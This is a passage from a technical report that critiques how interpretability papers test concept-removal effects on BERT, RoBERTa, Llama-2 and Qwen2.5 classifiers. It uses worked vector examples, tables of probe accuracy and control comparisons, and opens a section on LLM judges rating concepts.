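| MNLI | 87.69% | 82.08% | 88.12% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

This paper uses MNLI instead of AG News. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Yu and colleagues suspect that removing a concept has a smaller effect on this task because the relevant information is spread over several concepts, and the test removes only one.

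With two labels, every flip turns a right prediction wrong or a wrong one right, so the flip rate and the fall in accuracy together show how many flips went each way. On the movie data, 43.98 percent of the items flipped and accuracy fell by 40.40 points, so 42.19 percent of the items went from right to wrong and 1.79 percent from wrong to right. Subtracting the concept therefore flipped 44 percent of the correct predictions and 49 percent of the wrong ones. On toxicity, the same calculation gives 47 and 39 percent. The rates for wrong predictions are rough because there are few of them, but subtracting the concept seems to flip labels at a similar rate whether or not the model was right.

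A flip rate just under half may result from subtracting a cluster's average. Suppose the output layer classifies a review as negative whenever the first number in its sentence vector is above zero, and this number is spread evenly between 3 and 5 in a cluster of negative reviews. Subtracting the average of 4 leaves values between −1 and 1, so half of the reviews become positive. RoBERTa's real output layer is more complicated, and this example doesn't explain the small effect on MNLI. But for the other two tasks, the same subtraction would produce about the observed number of flips in any tight cluster whose members share a label.

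### From subtraction to projection

The two later methods use the projection introduced earlier:

x′ = x − (x·v / ‖v‖²)v

The fraction x·v / ‖v‖² is the number of copies of v that x contains, and projection takes out exactly that many.

Let x = (4, 1) and v = (3, 1), and again suppose that a first number above zero means "negative". Subtraction gives (1, 0), so the review stays negative. For projection, x·v = 13 and ‖v‖² = 10, so x contains 1.3 copies of v, and removing them leaves (0.1, −0.3). Doubling v to (6, 2) keeps its direction the same, but subtraction now gives (−2, −1), and the review becomes positive. Projection still gives (0.1, −0.3).

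Subtraction thus depends on the concept vector's length as well as its direction, which is why the random vectors in LACOAT's control need the same length. Projection depends only on direction and gives the same result for v and −v, so it makes no difference whether a review's representation points toward the concept or away from it.

Garg and colleagues state that their LACOAT baseline uses projection, whereas the original used subtraction. A row labelled "LACOAT" in their results therefore shows LACOAT's clusters tested with a different removal method.

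### CLVQ-VAE: a probe at layer 8

CLVQ-VAE takes hidden states from layer 8 of BERT or RoBERTa and learns a codebook from which a six-layer decoder can rebuild the hidden states of layer 12. Garg and colleagues span two layers because each layer adds to a running total, so the same information reappears when layers are examined one at a time. During training, the quantizer picks at random among the five nearest codebook vectors, favouring closer ones, which keeps more of the 400 vectors in use.

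The decoder can also read the encoder's output directly, before quantization, so it doesn't rely on the codebook for all its information. Garg and colleagues tested a version without this bypass. In seven of nine settings, removal lowered accuracy further with the bypass than without it. For BERT on movie reviews, accuracy after removal was 53.1 percent with the bypass and 75.6 percent without it. For RoBERTa on toxicity, removal lowered accuracy further without the bypass, to 51.5 percent, compared with 61.3 percent with it.

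The removal test has four steps:

1. Take the sentence vectors from the lower of the two layers. For BERT and RoBERTa, this is the marker's hidden state at layer 8.
2. Train a probe, a small network with two layers of weights, to predict the task label from these vectors.
3. Project the concept of the most influential word out of each vector that the probe has not been trained on.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the edited vectors, without retraining it.

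Garg and colleagues divide the data into 20 parts and repeat the procedure, holding out each part in turn.

The probe reads layer 8, so this test doesn't use the model's upper layers. RoBERTa labels 95 percent of news items correctly, but the probe is right on only 73 percent before anything is removed. Much of the information that an output layer can use therefore reaches the marker after layer 8. Attention in layers 9 to 12 could also restore a deleted verdict, because the marker still has access to the hidden states of "drags" and "flat", and a probe at layer 8 can't detect that.

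### A relative fall of 93 percent

The revised version of the CLVQ-VAE paper advertises a fall of 93 percent, which comes from RoBERTa on the movie reviews. The probe's accuracy went from 0.8777 to 0.0594. The difference is 81.8 percentage points, and dividing it by the starting accuracy gives

(0.8777 − 0.0594) / 0.8777 = 0.932

An accuracy of 6 percent on a task with two labels is far below chance, so the probe was not just guessing but labeled most negative passages positive and most positive ones negative. Accuracy fell much less in other settings. The falls below are calculated from the accuracies that Garg and colleagues report for three of their four models.

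| Model | Dataset | Probe before | Probe after | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Movie reviews | 87.8% | 5.9% | 81.8 | 93% |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 91.2% | 61.3% | 29.9 | 33% |
| RoBERTa | AG News | 72.8% | 9.9% | 62.8 | 86% |
| BERT | Movie reviews | 82.5% | 53.1% | 29.4 | 36% |
| BERT | Jigsaw | 90.0% | 73.7% | 16.2 | 18% |
| BERT | AG News | 74.6% | 64.9% | 9.7 | 13% |
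| Qwen2.5 | Movie reviews | 87.3% | 61.1% | 26.1 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jigsaw | 83.1% | 58.1% | 25.0 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | AG News | 88.8% | 75.4% | 13.4 | 15% |

The median relative fall in accuracy is 30 percent, about a third of the advertised figure. BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of layers and were given the same news items, but the relative fall is 13 percent for one and 86 percent for the other.

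CLVQ-VAE's lead over other methods also shrank as the comparison grew. The first version of the paper compared it with clustering, SAEs and single-layer codebooks on two models and two datasets, and removing CLVQ-VAE's concepts lowered accuracy the most in three of the four settings. The lead was tiny in one of those three, BERT on the toxicity data, where accuracy after removal was 0.736 for CLVQ-VAE and 0.758 for clustering, with a spread of more than 0.08 around each figure. The revised version covers four models and three datasets, and CLVQ-VAE is best in 5 of the 12 settings. That is still a respectable result against several other methods, but it doesn't support a general claim that the models rely more on CLVQ-VAE's concepts.

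These results depended heavily on the choice of layers. Garg and colleagues tried three pairs and chose layers 8 and 12, partly because removal had strong effects there. The headline figure therefore comes from a layer selected partly by the same test. When they tested RoBERTa on movie reviews, removing a concept at layer 8 lowered accuracy from 87.8 to 5.8 percent. At layer 4, in the middle pair, removal raised accuracy from 53.7 to 70.7 percent, and they suggest this may be because it took out noisy or redundant features. On toxicity, however, accuracy fell more at layer 4, from 76.9 to 17.3 percent, than at layer 8, where it fell from 91.2 to 58.5 percent.

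The test was much less sensitive to how the codebook was trained. When Garg and colleagues varied the randomness of the quantizer and the number of codebook vectors it could choose from, RoBERTa's accuracy on movie reviews after removal stayed between 7.8 and 9.1 percent. They acknowledge that the test can distinguish broad designs but can't detect finer differences in concept quality.

### VQLC: how much confidence is lost

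Yu and colleagues (2026) return to the last layer and use projection for VQLC, K-means and LACOAT. The current version of the paper reports the change in confidence (the probability given to the predicted label) and the share of predictions that change.

On RoBERTa's movie reviews, the change in confidence is between 0.484 and 0.499 for all three methods. It would be hard for them to differ, because when removal leaves an almost certain classifier with no information about the label, its confidence falls from about 1 to ½, a change of 0.5. With four news topics, it falls to ¼, a change of 0.75. VQLC scores 0.73 on RoBERTa's news items. On BERT, VQLC and LACOAT score 0.749 and 0.748 on news, and all three methods score between 0.479 and 0.508 on the other two datasets. Nearly all of these changes are as large as those a complete loss of information would produce.

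Such different methods probably give similar results because of the test's geometry. In the last layer, v represents a group of hidden states similar to the sentence vector x, so v and x point in similar directions. If θ is the angle between them, projecting out v leaves a vector of length ‖x‖ sin θ. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, only 31 percent of x's length remains, and at 0.99, 14 percent. Any method that groups similar sentence vectors will then remove most of x, whether or not people can understand the groups.

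When removing a concept leaves probabilities near 0.5, small differences in confidence can produce large differences in the number of flipped labels. A review labeled "negative" keeps that label at a probability of 0.51 but loses it at 0.49. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the codebook's starting vectors. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, confidence changed by 0.493 with the first and 0.478 with the second, but the share of predictions that changed was 46 percent with the first and 29 percent with the second. A researcher who saw only the flip rates would conclude that the starting vectors matter a great deal.

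The effects are smaller in the two models that Yu and colleagues did not fine-tune. The table gives the lowest and highest share of predictions that the three methods changed.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 35–48% | 48–52% | 27–37% | 6–8% |
| Jigsaw | 44–48% | 50–54% | 4–14% | 15–16% |
| AG News | 83–88% | 34–88% | 35% | 19–20% |

VQLC's change in confidence on Qwen2.5 is only 0.09 for movie reviews and 0.195 for news. Fine-tuning is a likely reason for the gap between Qwen2.5 and RoBERTa. After fine-tuning, the marker's last hidden state in RoBERTa is used only to carry the label to the output layer. The final token's hidden state in Qwen2.5 is used to choose among many thousands of possible next tokens, so the evidence for a label may lie in directions that a single concept vector doesn't cover.

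VQLC's advantage is clearest in these harder cases. On Llama-2, it changes 37 percent of movie predictions, compared with 32 percent for LACOAT and 27 percent for K-means. It changes 14 percent of toxicity predictions, compared with 6 percent for LACOAT and 4 percent for K-means. On RoBERTa and BERT, no method leads consistently.

### Why the numbers can't be ranked across papers

Someone who read only the headline results might conclude that CLVQ-VAE, with its fall of 93 percent, finds far more important concepts than LACOAT, which flips 44 percent of labels. The two figures come from different tests:

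| | LACOAT | CLVQ-VAE | VQLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the sentence vector | Last | Lower layer of a pair (8 of 12 in BERT and RoBERTa) | Last |
| Concept removed | Average of a cluster, usually of other sentence vectors | Codebook vector of the most influential word | Codebook vector of the sentence vector itself |
| How it is removed | Subtraction | Projection | Projection |
| What predicts the label afterwards | The model's own output layer | A probe with two layers of weights | A linear probe in the first version |
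| Main measure | Accuracy and share of labels flipped | Relative fall in probe accuracy | Fall in probe accuracy in the first version, change in confidence in the current one |

Converting the falls in accuracy to the same unit doesn't make them comparable. In LACOAT's test on movie reviews, accuracy fell from 96.31 to 55.91 percent, a relative fall of 42 percent. If removing a concept can at worst leave a classifier guessing, accuracy can't drop much below 50 percent, so a relative fall from 96 percent can't be much larger than 48 percent. CLVQ-VAE exceeded that limit because its edited vectors led the probe to the opposite answer. LACOAT removed (96.31 − 55.91) / (96.31 − 50) = 87 percent of the accuracy above guessing.

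The number of labels similarly affects comparisons between datasets. A removal that left RoBERTa guessing would lower its accuracy by about 46 points on movie reviews, 42 on toxicity and 70 on news. In the first version of the VQLC paper, the three methods lowered the accuracy of a probe on RoBERTa's vectors by 41 to 48 percent on movie reviews, 37 to 39 percent on toxicity and 67 to 68 percent on news. The news concepts look the most important mainly because AG News has four labels.

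Starting accuracies also vary, even within a paper. Garg and colleagues give the probe's original accuracy for RoBERTa on movie reviews as 87.8 percent in their main reference values and 76.0 percent in their analysis of the quantizer. The same accuracy after removal would be a different relative fall from each.

The two versions of the VQLC paper show how much results can depend on the test itself. In the first version, removing a concept from Qwen2.5's movie-review vectors lowered probe accuracy by 35 to 40 percent, depending on the method. In the current version, removal changes only 6 to 8 percent of predictions. Accuracy can't fall by more percentage points than the percentage of predictions that change, so these results can't describe the same predictions. Yu and colleagues redesigned parts of VQLC between the versions, but the figures for K-means and LACOAT changed just as much. In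 a separate comparison with SAEs in the current version, removing a concept found by VQLC changes 44 percent of Qwen2.5's predictions on movie reviews.

The rankings and the sizes of the effects both changed between the first version and the current one. For BERT on the toxicity data, the first version reported a fall of 67 percent for VQLC and 16 percent for LACOAT. The current version reports that 50 percent of predictions changed for VQLC and 51 percent for LACOAT. The first version also reported each codebook's best result from three random starting points, while the current one reports averages.

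The most useful comparisons available are between methods tested in the same paper, since these at least share a layer, a form of removal and a measure. Even then, the method with the largest effect can depend on the dataset. On RoBERTa, removing K-means concepts changes the most movie predictions (48 percent, compared with 46 for VQLC and 35 for LACOAT), but LACOAT has the largest effect on toxicity predictions and VQLC on news predictions.

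## What a fall in accuracy after removal does and does not prove

When Garg and colleagues removed a CLVQ-VAE concept from each movie review, the accuracy of their probe on RoBERTa's sentence vectors fell to 5.9 percent. Because the task has only two labels, swapping the probe's "positive" and "negative" answers would raise its accuracy to 94.1 percent. The edited vectors still separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so the removal can't have deleted the sentiment information.

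### Accuracy below chance

If removal had erased sentiment, the probe's accuracy would have fallen to about 50 percent, the level expected from random guessing. The drop from 87.8 to 50 percent accounts for 37.8 points of the fall. The other 44.1 points, more than half of the total, come from systematically wrong answers.

Garg and colleagues rank methods by how low accuracy goes, so reversed answers count in a method's favour. Ranking the same results by closeness to 50 percent would put CLVQ-VAE last of the five methods, behind the cross-layer SAE, which left the probe at 43.6 percent, and clustering, which left it at 62.7. That ranking fits the word "removal" better, but it isn't a better measure of concept quality.

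The swapped answers are also more accurate than the original ones. If both labels are equally common and the probe makes both kinds of mistake equally often, its answers carry

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits about the label, where a is its accuracy. This gives 0.46 bits before the removal and 0.68 bits after it.

On AG News, the accuracy of RoBERTa's probe after removal was 9.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Swapping the probe's answers is less useful with four topics, but picking at random among the three topics the probe did not choose would give 30 percent accuracy.

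### How a projection can reverse a label

Suppose a sentence vector has two numbers, and the probe answers "negative" when the second is above zero. The first number is large and about the same for every text. Let the invented review be x = (10, 1), and let the concept from its most influential word be z = (10, 2). Then x·z = 102 and ‖z‖² = 104, so x contains about 0.98 copies of z. Projecting z out leaves

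(10, 1) − 0.98 × (10, 2) ≈ (0.19, −0.96)

The second number has changed sign, and the probe now answers "positive".

More generally, if x = (a, b) and z = (a, c), the second number after projection is a²(b − c) / (a² + c²). The label flips whenever c has the same sign as b and a larger magnitude. For a favourable review (10, −1) with the concept (10, −2), the second number becomes +0.96, so its label flips too. The probe would be wrong about every review, and swapping its answers would correct them all. If the concept vector were (10, 0.5) instead, the invented review would keep its label.

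This could explain the 5.9 percent, but nobody has tested whether it does. It fits the average cosine similarity that Garg and colleagues report between codebook vectors, which is 0.75 for RoBERTa on movie reviews and 0.91 on news. Values this high suggest that the vectors share a large common part, like the 10 in the example. (The vectors (10, 2) and (10, −2) have a similarity of 0.92.) The hidden state of a word like "terrible" at layer 8 also plausibly contains more sentiment than that of the classification marker, which may collect much of its information about the verdict in later layers.

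### The choice of word can carry the label

The projection example explains a reversal, but not why the answers became more informative. The way the test selects concepts could explain that. For each review, the test picks the word that most strongly favored the class RoBERTa predicted, whether negative or positive. RoBERTa is usually right, so the concepts the test removes from negative reviews differ systematically from those it removes from positive ones.

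In an extreme case, the sentence vectors could contain no information about sentiment because every review has the same vector, x = (10, 0). Removing the direction (10, 2) from the negative reviews and (10, −2) from the positive ones changes the second number to −1.9 for every negative review and +1.9 for every positive one. The label can now be predicted perfectly from the edited vectors, and all of that information came from the choice of which direction to remove from each review.

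Something like this may have happened at layer 4, where removal made the probe more accurate on the movie reviews. The edit may have added information about sentiment, because the prediction from the top of the network helped determine which concept to remove. Garg and colleagues suggest instead that the edit took out noise. On toxicity at the same layer, swapping the answers after removal would again have made them more accurate than the original ones (82.7 percent, compared with 76.9).

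Retraining the probe on the edited vectors wouldn't fix this, because a new probe could learn to infer the label from the choice of word. A better test would select the word without using the predicted class. VQLC avoids the problem in the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, where the concept depends only on the sentence vector. An edit computed from that vector alone can make the information in it easier or harder to read, but it can't add any.

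### Why a random direction is a weak control

All of these tests need a comparison, since any edit might lower accuracy. The simplest comparison is to remove a random direction. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to lie near any of the axes, so its expected squared cosine with a hidden state x is 1/d. A RoBERTa hidden state has 768 dimensions, which makes this about 0.0013.

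Projecting a direction out of x removes a share of x's squared length equal to the squared cosine similarity between the two. A random direction removes about 0.13 percent, while a concept vector with a cosine similarity of 0.95 removes 90 percent. If removing the concept vector lowers accuracy more, the reason may simply be that it takes away hundreds of times more of x's squared length.

LACOAT's control avoids this mismatch by subtracting a random vector of the same length as the concept vector. But the random vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction the output layer uses. Its cosine with a given direction is typically about 1/√768 = 0.036, so it shifts a linear score by about 4 percent as much as a vector of the same length along that direction. The control flipped almost no labels, as we would expect from so small a shift.

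Removing random directions lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa's probe by 5.9 points on movie reviews and 4 points on news, compared with about half a point or less in the other ten of Garg and colleagues' twelve settings. These are also the two settings in which CLVQ-VAE's accuracy after removal was below chance. If such a small edit changes so many answers, many sentence vectors must lie very close to the probe's boundary and have a label signal that is small compared with their length. The reversal in the two-number example can occur only under the same conditions.

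Lamsiyah and colleagues say that an intervention needs controls of matched magnitude, among other checks. For a projection, the controls could be random vectors at the same angle θ to x as the concept. Removing such a vector leaves a fraction sin²θ of everything in x, plus some noise. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, less than a tenth of x's information about sentiment, actors or anything else remains. If removing the random vectors lowered accuracy as much as removing the concept did, the drop would be due to the angle and not to the concept's meaning.

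### Removing a different concept

Garg and colleagues also ran a stronger control. For each text, they removed five other active codebook vectors, one at a time, and averaged the results. A vector is active if the method assigned at least some words in the dataset to it. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points. The second-to-last column divides the fall from removing other vectors by the fall from removing the chosen one, and the last column shows the average similarity between codebook vectors.

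| Model and dataset | Chosen concept | Other active vectors | Random direction | Other ÷ chosen | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, movies | 81.8 | 25.8 | 5.9 | 32% | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 29.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 8% | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 62.8 | 44.1 | 4.0 | 70% | 0.91 |
| BERT, movies | 29.4 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 16% | 0.48 |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 16.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 24% | 0.31 |
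| BERT, AG News | 9.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, movies | 26.1 | 16.7 | −0.2 | 64% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5, Jigsaw | 25.0 | 17.9 | −0.5 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, AG News | 13.4 | 17.4 | −0.1 | 130% | 0.69 |

Removing the chosen concept lowers accuracy more than removing other vectors in eight of the nine settings, and Garg and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to that concept. This is convincing for BERT, where removing other vectors lowers accuracy by at most a quarter as much. It is much less convincing for RoBERTa on news, where accuracy falls from 72.75 to 28.63 percent when they remove other vectors and to 9.92 percent when they remove the chosen one, so most of the fall doesn't depend on having found the right concept. In the ninth setting, Qwen2.5 on news, removing other vectors lowers accuracy more than removing the chosen one.

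The average similarity in the last column may explain this. In the four settings where it is 0.6 or less, removing other vectors does 8 to 24 percent as much damage as removing the chosen concept. In the five where it is higher, the figure is 32 to 130 percent. Nine settings from three models don't prove much, but the pattern makes sense, because at a similarity of 0.91, projecting out one vector also removes about 82 percent of the squared length of another. The control therefore deletes much of the chosen concept as well. Researchers could make the comparison cleaner by subtracting the average hidden state from every vector before the test, which would remove the part the vectors share.

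The control is also more likely to draw distant vectors, since the chance of drawing a vector is proportional to its distance from the chosen one. If the method assigned the invented review's key word to "failed humour", the control will draw vectors for praise or unrelated words more often than "slow plot". It can therefore show that the probe is more sensitive to a negative concept than to a typical other concept, but not that it is sensitive to failed humour in particular.

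The two-number example gives a similar result. Removing a concept with the opposite label, (10, −2), from x = (10, 1) raises the second number to 2.9, so the probe stays right. Removing a concept like (10, 2), which has the same label as x, makes the probe wrong. If the removed concepts were split equally between the two kinds, accuracy would be 50 percent, and a preference for distant vectors would raise it somewhat. The actual accuracy after removal for RoBERTa on movie reviews is 62 percent.

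### Removing a concept or removing the label

In the last layer of a fine-tuned model, even a specific effect may not depend on a specific concept. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95 percent of LACOAT's sentiment clusters have a single dominant label. Yu and colleagues found that, in the training data, the most influential hidden state belonged to a cluster with the predicted label more than 99 percent of the time. The LACOAT test therefore nearly always subtracts an average over texts that share the predicted label.

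Suppose one cluster contains negative reviews that complain about dialogue and has the average vector (4, 1, 0), while another contains negative reviews that complain about special effects and has the average vector (4, 0, 1). The output layer uses only the first number and predicts "negative" if it is above zero. A review that complains about dialogue has the vector (3.5, 1, 0). Subtracting either average changes the first number to −0.5 and flips the label, so the test scores "special effects" and "dialogue" equally.

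To test the finer concept, a researcher could subtract only what sets a cluster apart from other clusters with the same label. The two clusters average (4, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) for "dialogue". Subtracting this doesn't change the label, which is the right result because the output layer doesn't use the distinction. A similar control for CLVQ-VAE and VQLC could take every replacement concept from texts with the same label.

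If the last layer's purpose is to hold the model's prediction, the removal test only confirms that the prediction is there. LACOAT may still offer a reasonable explanation of that prediction by showing a user similar negative reviews. The test could be more informative in models whose clusters follow the label less closely. A single label dominated 78 percent of BERT's last-layer clusters and 67 percent of Llama-2's.

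### Turning an SAE feature into something to remove

Clusters and codebooks supply a vector to remove for each concept, but researchers can remove an SAE feature in several ways. They can use its encoder weights, its decoder column or the average of the hidden states on which it is active as the vector, or they can set its activation to zero and run the decoder.

Garg and colleagues projected out the encoder weights of an SAE's ten most active features. On Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, this lowered accuracy by less than 2 percent in every case, and a few times accuracy rose slightly. A different SAE design gave similar results, except on Qwen2.5's toxicity data, where accuracy fell by 16.4 percent. Garg and colleagues suggest that the SAEs spread each concept across many features, so no small group matters much. But on BERT's news vectors, removing a single-layer SAE's top features lowered accuracy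 by 64 percent, more than any other method did.

Encoder weights are a questionable choice for this test. They serve to distinguish one feature from others, so they don't necessarily point toward the hidden states on which the feature is active, and projecting them out may barely change those states. Small effects could therefore be due to the choice of vector rather than the SAE.

In the VQLC paper, Yu and colleagues tried four edits based on SAE features, using existing SAEs for Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the change in the model's confidence.

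| What the edit removes | Qwen, news | Qwen, toxicity | Qwen, movies | Gemma, news | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC concept | 0.444 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Average of hidden states with the same strongest feature | 0.338 | 0.093 | 0.058 | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| Average of hidden states with the same five strongest features | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.074 | 0.031 |
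| Activity of the strongest feature | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Activity of the five strongest features | 0.207 | 0.327 | 0.062 | 0.229 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

For Qwen on news items, the strongest feature appears eleven times as important when the researchers average hidden states as when they set the feature's activity to zero (0.338 and 0.030). For Gemma on news items, zeroing has nine times the effect of averaging. In their main text, Yu and colleagues compare VQLC with the averaged hidden states, and VQLC has the larger effect on all three datasets. When the other edits are included, VQLC has the largest effect in only three of the six columns.

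The 0.338 also reflects more than one feature. An average of hidden states contains everything those states have in common, including the shared part that made the codebook vectors so similar. Projecting out the average is much like removing a cluster, with the SAE used only to group the hidden states.

Setting features to zero has a different problem, which is that an SAE never rebuilds a hidden state exactly. Suppose the hidden state is (5, 2), the SAE rebuilds it as (4.6, 1.2), and the model answers "Sports" when the second number is above 1.5. The reconstruction loses that answer before any feature is changed. If a feature contributes (3, 0) to the reconstruction, zeroing it gives (1.6, 1.2), and a careless researcher would blame the feature for a label change that the reconstruction error caused.

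Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that keeps the part the SAE failed to rebuild. With f for the original feature values and f′ for the edited ones, it is

x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

In the example, this gives (2, 2), and the answer is still "Sports". They also recommend a null edit, which puts the hidden state through the same procedure without changing any feature. Yu and colleagues describe decoding the edited features back into a hidden state but don't mention restoring the error, so their figures for zeroed features may include damage from the reconstruction.

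### Concepts trained to have large effects

HI-Concept, which had large removal effects in the comparisons by Le Bail and colleagues and by Ranjbar and colleagues, takes the effect of removal into account when learning its concepts. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models’ Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, argue that earlier methods find features that are merely correlated with a prediction. They compare this to ice cream sales, which rise with sunburns because hot weather causes both. Removing a merely correlated concept shouldn't change a prediction, just as banning ice cream wouldn't prevent sunburns.

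The method turns a hidden state into a short list of concept values, and a small network rebuilds the hidden state from the list. During training, the method sets some concept values to zero and measures how much the classifier's output changes. One term in the training objective rewards large changes. Other terms reward rebuilding the hidden state accurately, keeping the classifier's original predictions, and learning concepts that differ from one another.

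Zhao and colleagues tested each term on a BERT news classifier with ten concepts. Removing a concept changed the share of recovered labels by an average of 2.95 percentage points without the reward for large changes and 10.54 points with it. The reward more than tripled the effect of removal, but the full set of concepts recovered about 99.9 percent of the classifier's labels in both cases.

Without the term that keeps the original predictions, removing the concepts lowered accuracy even more, by 17.41 points. But these concepts recovered only 68 percent of the labels, and Zhao and colleagues say this result can't be trusted. A researcher who looked only at the fall in accuracy would have chosen the worst of the five versions tested.

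Training concepts this way makes sense if people want to know what a classifier depends on, because it searches for directions that affect the classifier. A few selected examples also suggest that the search can find recognisable topics. A high-impact concept had keywords such as "NBA", "football" and "coach", while a concept from ConceptSHAP with almost no impact included "one", "two" and "new".

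However, the removal score is no longer an independent test, since the method was trained on it. Training can raise the score by finding what the classifier uses, or by adjusting the rebuilding network so that setting an entry in the list to zero drastically changes the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues compare two rebuilt states, one with the concept and one without, so a constant reconstruction error largely cancels out. But the effect they measure still depends on how their network rebuilds the state when a concept is missing.

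The HI-Concept paper also reports that effects tend to be largest when the number of concepts is close to the number of classes, and that most concepts in later layers correspond to a single class. We would expect both results if the reward favours concepts that stand for labels. Researchers could check HI-Concept independently with an edit that was not used in training, such as deleting the relevant sentences from the article.

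### Backup pathways

A small fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a model may have redundant pathways to the same answer. Suppose "the plot drags" and "the jokes fall flat" each add 1 to a score, and the model answers "negative" when the score is above 0.5. Removing either concept alone leaves the label unchanged, so their effect appears only when both are removed.

Zhao and colleagues' results for principal components look like an extreme version of this. On the BERT news classifier, ten components recovered 99.79 percent of the labels, but removing one changed that figure by only 0.01 points on average. Garg and colleagues' SAE tests give similar evidence. With the cross-layer SAE on BERT's movie-review vectors, accuracy was 68.8 percent after they removed one feature, 50.2 percent after five and 46.6 percent after ten. Removing concepts in groups can reveal such backups,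 but the number of possible groups grows very quickly.

### Vectors that the model never produces

Removal can also push a hidden state outside the range the classifier was trained on. Suppose the label depends on one number, which is 1 for negative reviews and 0 for positive ones, and the classifier labels a review negative when the number is above 0.5. A projection that shrinks every component to a tenth changes the 1 to 0.1. The classifier then labels every review positive, and its accuracy falls to 50 percent. But a new classifier with a threshold between 0 and 0.1 would still label every review correctly, so even an accuracy of 50 percent doesn't prove that the information is gone.

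Lamsiyah and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to replace the removed value with one that occurs naturally. In the earlier example with sentence vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), the component along the concept (10, 2) is about 10.0 for the negative review and 9.6 for the positive one. Setting it to the average of 9.8 instead of zero changes the negative review from (10, 1) to about (9.81, 0.96). The review keeps its label, whereas deleting the whole component reversed it. The two edits lead to opposite labels because the two reviews share nearly all of that component.

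### The patching illusion

An edit can also produce its effect by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from a 2024 study by Makelov and others on patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one text into the hidden state of another. The patched direction combined a component that was correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output with a normally dormant component that could affect the output. Patching carried the signal from the first component into the second, which changed the answer.

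The three-number example from the start of the report works in this way. There, S = (1, 1, 0) seemed to control the score, which was the sum of the second and third numbers. Patching each component separately shows that this was an illusion. Copying the first number from the negative review gives (2, 0, 0), which leaves the positive review's score at 0. Copying the second number changes nothing, because it is zero in both reviews. The score changes only when the patch is made along S, which combines the two components.

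Averaging real hidden states gives some protection against picking up a dormant component. The second number is zero in both reviews, so it is zero in any average of them, and a cluster built from such reviews could not include the dormant component. A method that searches for directions with large effects lacks this protection, because it favors components that strongly affect the output, even if they are dormant. The risk is therefore greater for HI-Concept than for LACOAT, although nobody seems to have tested either for it.

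### What a well-controlled removal establishes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether RoBERTa relies on "failed humour". They fix the concept vector in advance and select reviews without looking at RoBERTa's predictions. In each review, they replace the concept's component with its value from a similar negative review that doesn't mention jokes, then run RoBERTa's remaining layers. RoBERTa's confidence falls by 0.30 on average. It falls by 0.05 after the same replacement for other negative concepts, such as "slow plot", and by 0.02 after random edits of the same size.

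This would be good evidence that RoBERTa's output on these reviews depends on that component at that layer, and that the dependence isn't due to the size of the edit or to a general "negative" signal. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that a controlled effect supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but that explaining the unmodified computation takes more evidence. The component might still respond to quotation marks or exclamation marks, which are common in reviews that quote bad jokes. To check whether the component's name is accurate, the researcher could rewrite the reviews so that the jokes succeed and everything else stays the same.

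Each of the published tests meets some of these conditions. Garg and colleagues' results for BERT have the best control, but a separate probe makes the predictions, so the results show what that probe depends on. LACOAT uses RoBERTa's own output layer but compares its concepts only with random vectors. Its results are good evidence that the model's prediction depends on the part of the sentence vector that similar reviews share, but they don't show whether information more specific than the label also affects the prediction.

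## Ratings by language models and by people

Removing a concept can flip a model's prediction even if nobody could say what the concept means. To find out whether concepts make sense, researchers show them to people or language models and ask for a rating, a ranking or a guess. A careful judge could tell a concept about bad dialogue from one about bad special effects, a distinction that sentiment labels don't capture. But in most of the published studies, the judges either knew the predicted label or had to guess it, so a concept could score well just by indicating the right label.

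### Judges who know the predicted label

Garg and colleagues had four language models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash) rate concepts from CLVQ-VAE and three rival methods. A judge saw a text, the label the model had predicted, and the concept each method assigned to the text's most influential word. Each concept appeared as its ten most frequent words, or as up to five sentences if it consisted mainly of sentence vectors. The judge rated each concept from 1 to 3 for how well it would support the predicted label.

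For the invented review about the dragging plot, the judge would know that the model had answered "negative". The list "awful, worst, waste, dull" supports that answer at least as well as a list about failed humour, although it would fit any other negative review just as well. The instructions were also generous, since a recognisable general connection to the label was enough for a 3, and Garg and colleagues asked for leniency on toxic comments.

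The ratings were still low. In the table, a win means a method's average rating beat one rival's for one combination of model and dataset. The last two columns follow from the win rates and average reciprocal ranks that Garg and colleagues report, assuming 12 combinations and no ties.

| Method | Mean rating | Wins | Times first | Times last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 1.890 | 66.7% | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
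| Single-layer codebook | 1.823 | 44.4% | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Cross-layer SAE | 1.800 | 44.4% | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Clustering | 1.675 | 44.4% | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

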